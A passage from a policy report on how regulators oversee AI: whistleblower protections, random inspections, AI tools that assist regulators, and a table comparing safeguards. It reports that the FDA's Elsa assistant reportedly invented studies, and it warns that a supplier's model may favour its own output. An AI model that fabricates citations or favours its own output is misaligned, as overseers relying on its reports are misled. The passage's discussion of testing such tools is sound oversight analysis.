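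In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given different duties. California's SB 53 requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers, according to *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025). But its main protections cover employees responsible for managing the most serious risks, so an engineer in another department who notices something wrong may have less protection.

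Safeguards that rely on people to raise an alarm are useful only if those people can see the problem and someone else will respond. New York's hiring software law failed because rejected applicants could not see that an employer had used the software. In Telangana's food programme, officials agreed that the system had made a mistake about Bismillah Bee's family but still refused to restore the family's subsidy. These safeguards can also direct attention to the people who are best at complaining. A company's competitors can afford lawyers, but a domestic worker recorded by a smart camera may not know where to complain.

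Patrols are therefore still needed to find harms that victims can't notice. An agency with ten inspectors might use eight to answer complaints and two to check randomly chosen companies that nobody has complained about. If the two found as many violations as the eight, the agency would know that many violations go unreported.

### AI tools for the regulator

Hadfield and Clark argue that regulating AI will almost certainly require other AI systems, because the technology is too fast and complex for people to watch unaided. They give little evidence that such tools already work, but a 2021 study provides some. Researchers trained software to find brick kilns in satellite images of Bangladesh, where the environmental regulator can't visit every district, and found that 77 percent of the kilns stood illegally close to a school. The software gave the regulator information it lacked, and an inspector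 could confirm each result by visiting the site.

More recent tools help officials read, and their errors are harder to notice. In June 2025, the FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa to summarise documents and speed up reviews. The following month, employees told CNN that it had invented studies. Reviewers save little time if they have to check every citation, but they may approve a drug based on invented studies if they stop checking. Still, a tool can outperform tired people at a narrow task, as the automated check did in Anthropic's test of its own product.

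Suppose an agency receives 10,000 incident reports, of which 100 are serious, and a tool flags 90 percent of the serious ones and 5 percent of the rest. Staff would read 585 reports instead of 10,000, but the tool would have discarded ten serious ones. If the agency read 500 of the discarded reports at random, it would have only about a 42 percent chance of finding even one of the ten. It would learn more by mixing 50 reports it already knew to be serious into the tool's input and counting how many the tool flagged.

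Somebody in the agency must be able to design that test and be willing to stop using a tool that fails it. If a regulator buys its assistant from a company it oversees, the model may favour its own output, and the supplier could change or withdraw the tool. An agency could reduce this risk by running a downloadable model on its own computers, though that requires technical staff.

AI tools mostly reduce the time and information an overseer needs. They don't make an agency more independent or give it new powers. The office that receives California's incident reports could use an AI tool to sort them within minutes, but the reporting section of SB 53 would still give it no authority to order a fix.

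### How the options compare

The best choice of safeguard depends on why the existing overseer falls short. An understaffed agency gains most from safeguards that reduce its workload. If the agency is captured, the public needs a way to act without going through it. Where there is no overseer, courts and publicity may be the only safeguards until a legislature gives someone the power to act.

| Safeguard | If the overseer is thin | If the overseer is captured | If the overseer is absent |
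|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a foreign regulator | Saves much of the review work, but local monitoring remains | Foreign findings can embarrass officials who ignore them | Nobody can adopt or enforce the foreign decision |
| Licensed private regulators | Leaves fewer bodies to watch, if the state can judge their work | Officials may leave lenient regulators in place | Nobody can license or remove them |
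| Liability and insurance | Helps with provable harms that a company can afford to pay for | Victims can sue without the agency's consent | Works if courts can reach the developer |
| Rules that fail closed | Prevents approval by neglect, but creates backlogs | Officials can still approve a bad system, though they must do so openly | Works only if someone else, such as a public buyer, controls access |
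| Whistleblowers, journalists and civil society | Finds cases cheaply, but someone must follow them up | Can expose the capture | Brings publicity, and sometimes a new law |
| AI tools for regulators | Saves reading time, if staff test the tool | Officials can ignore what the tool finds | Gives outsiders better evidence, but no power to use it |
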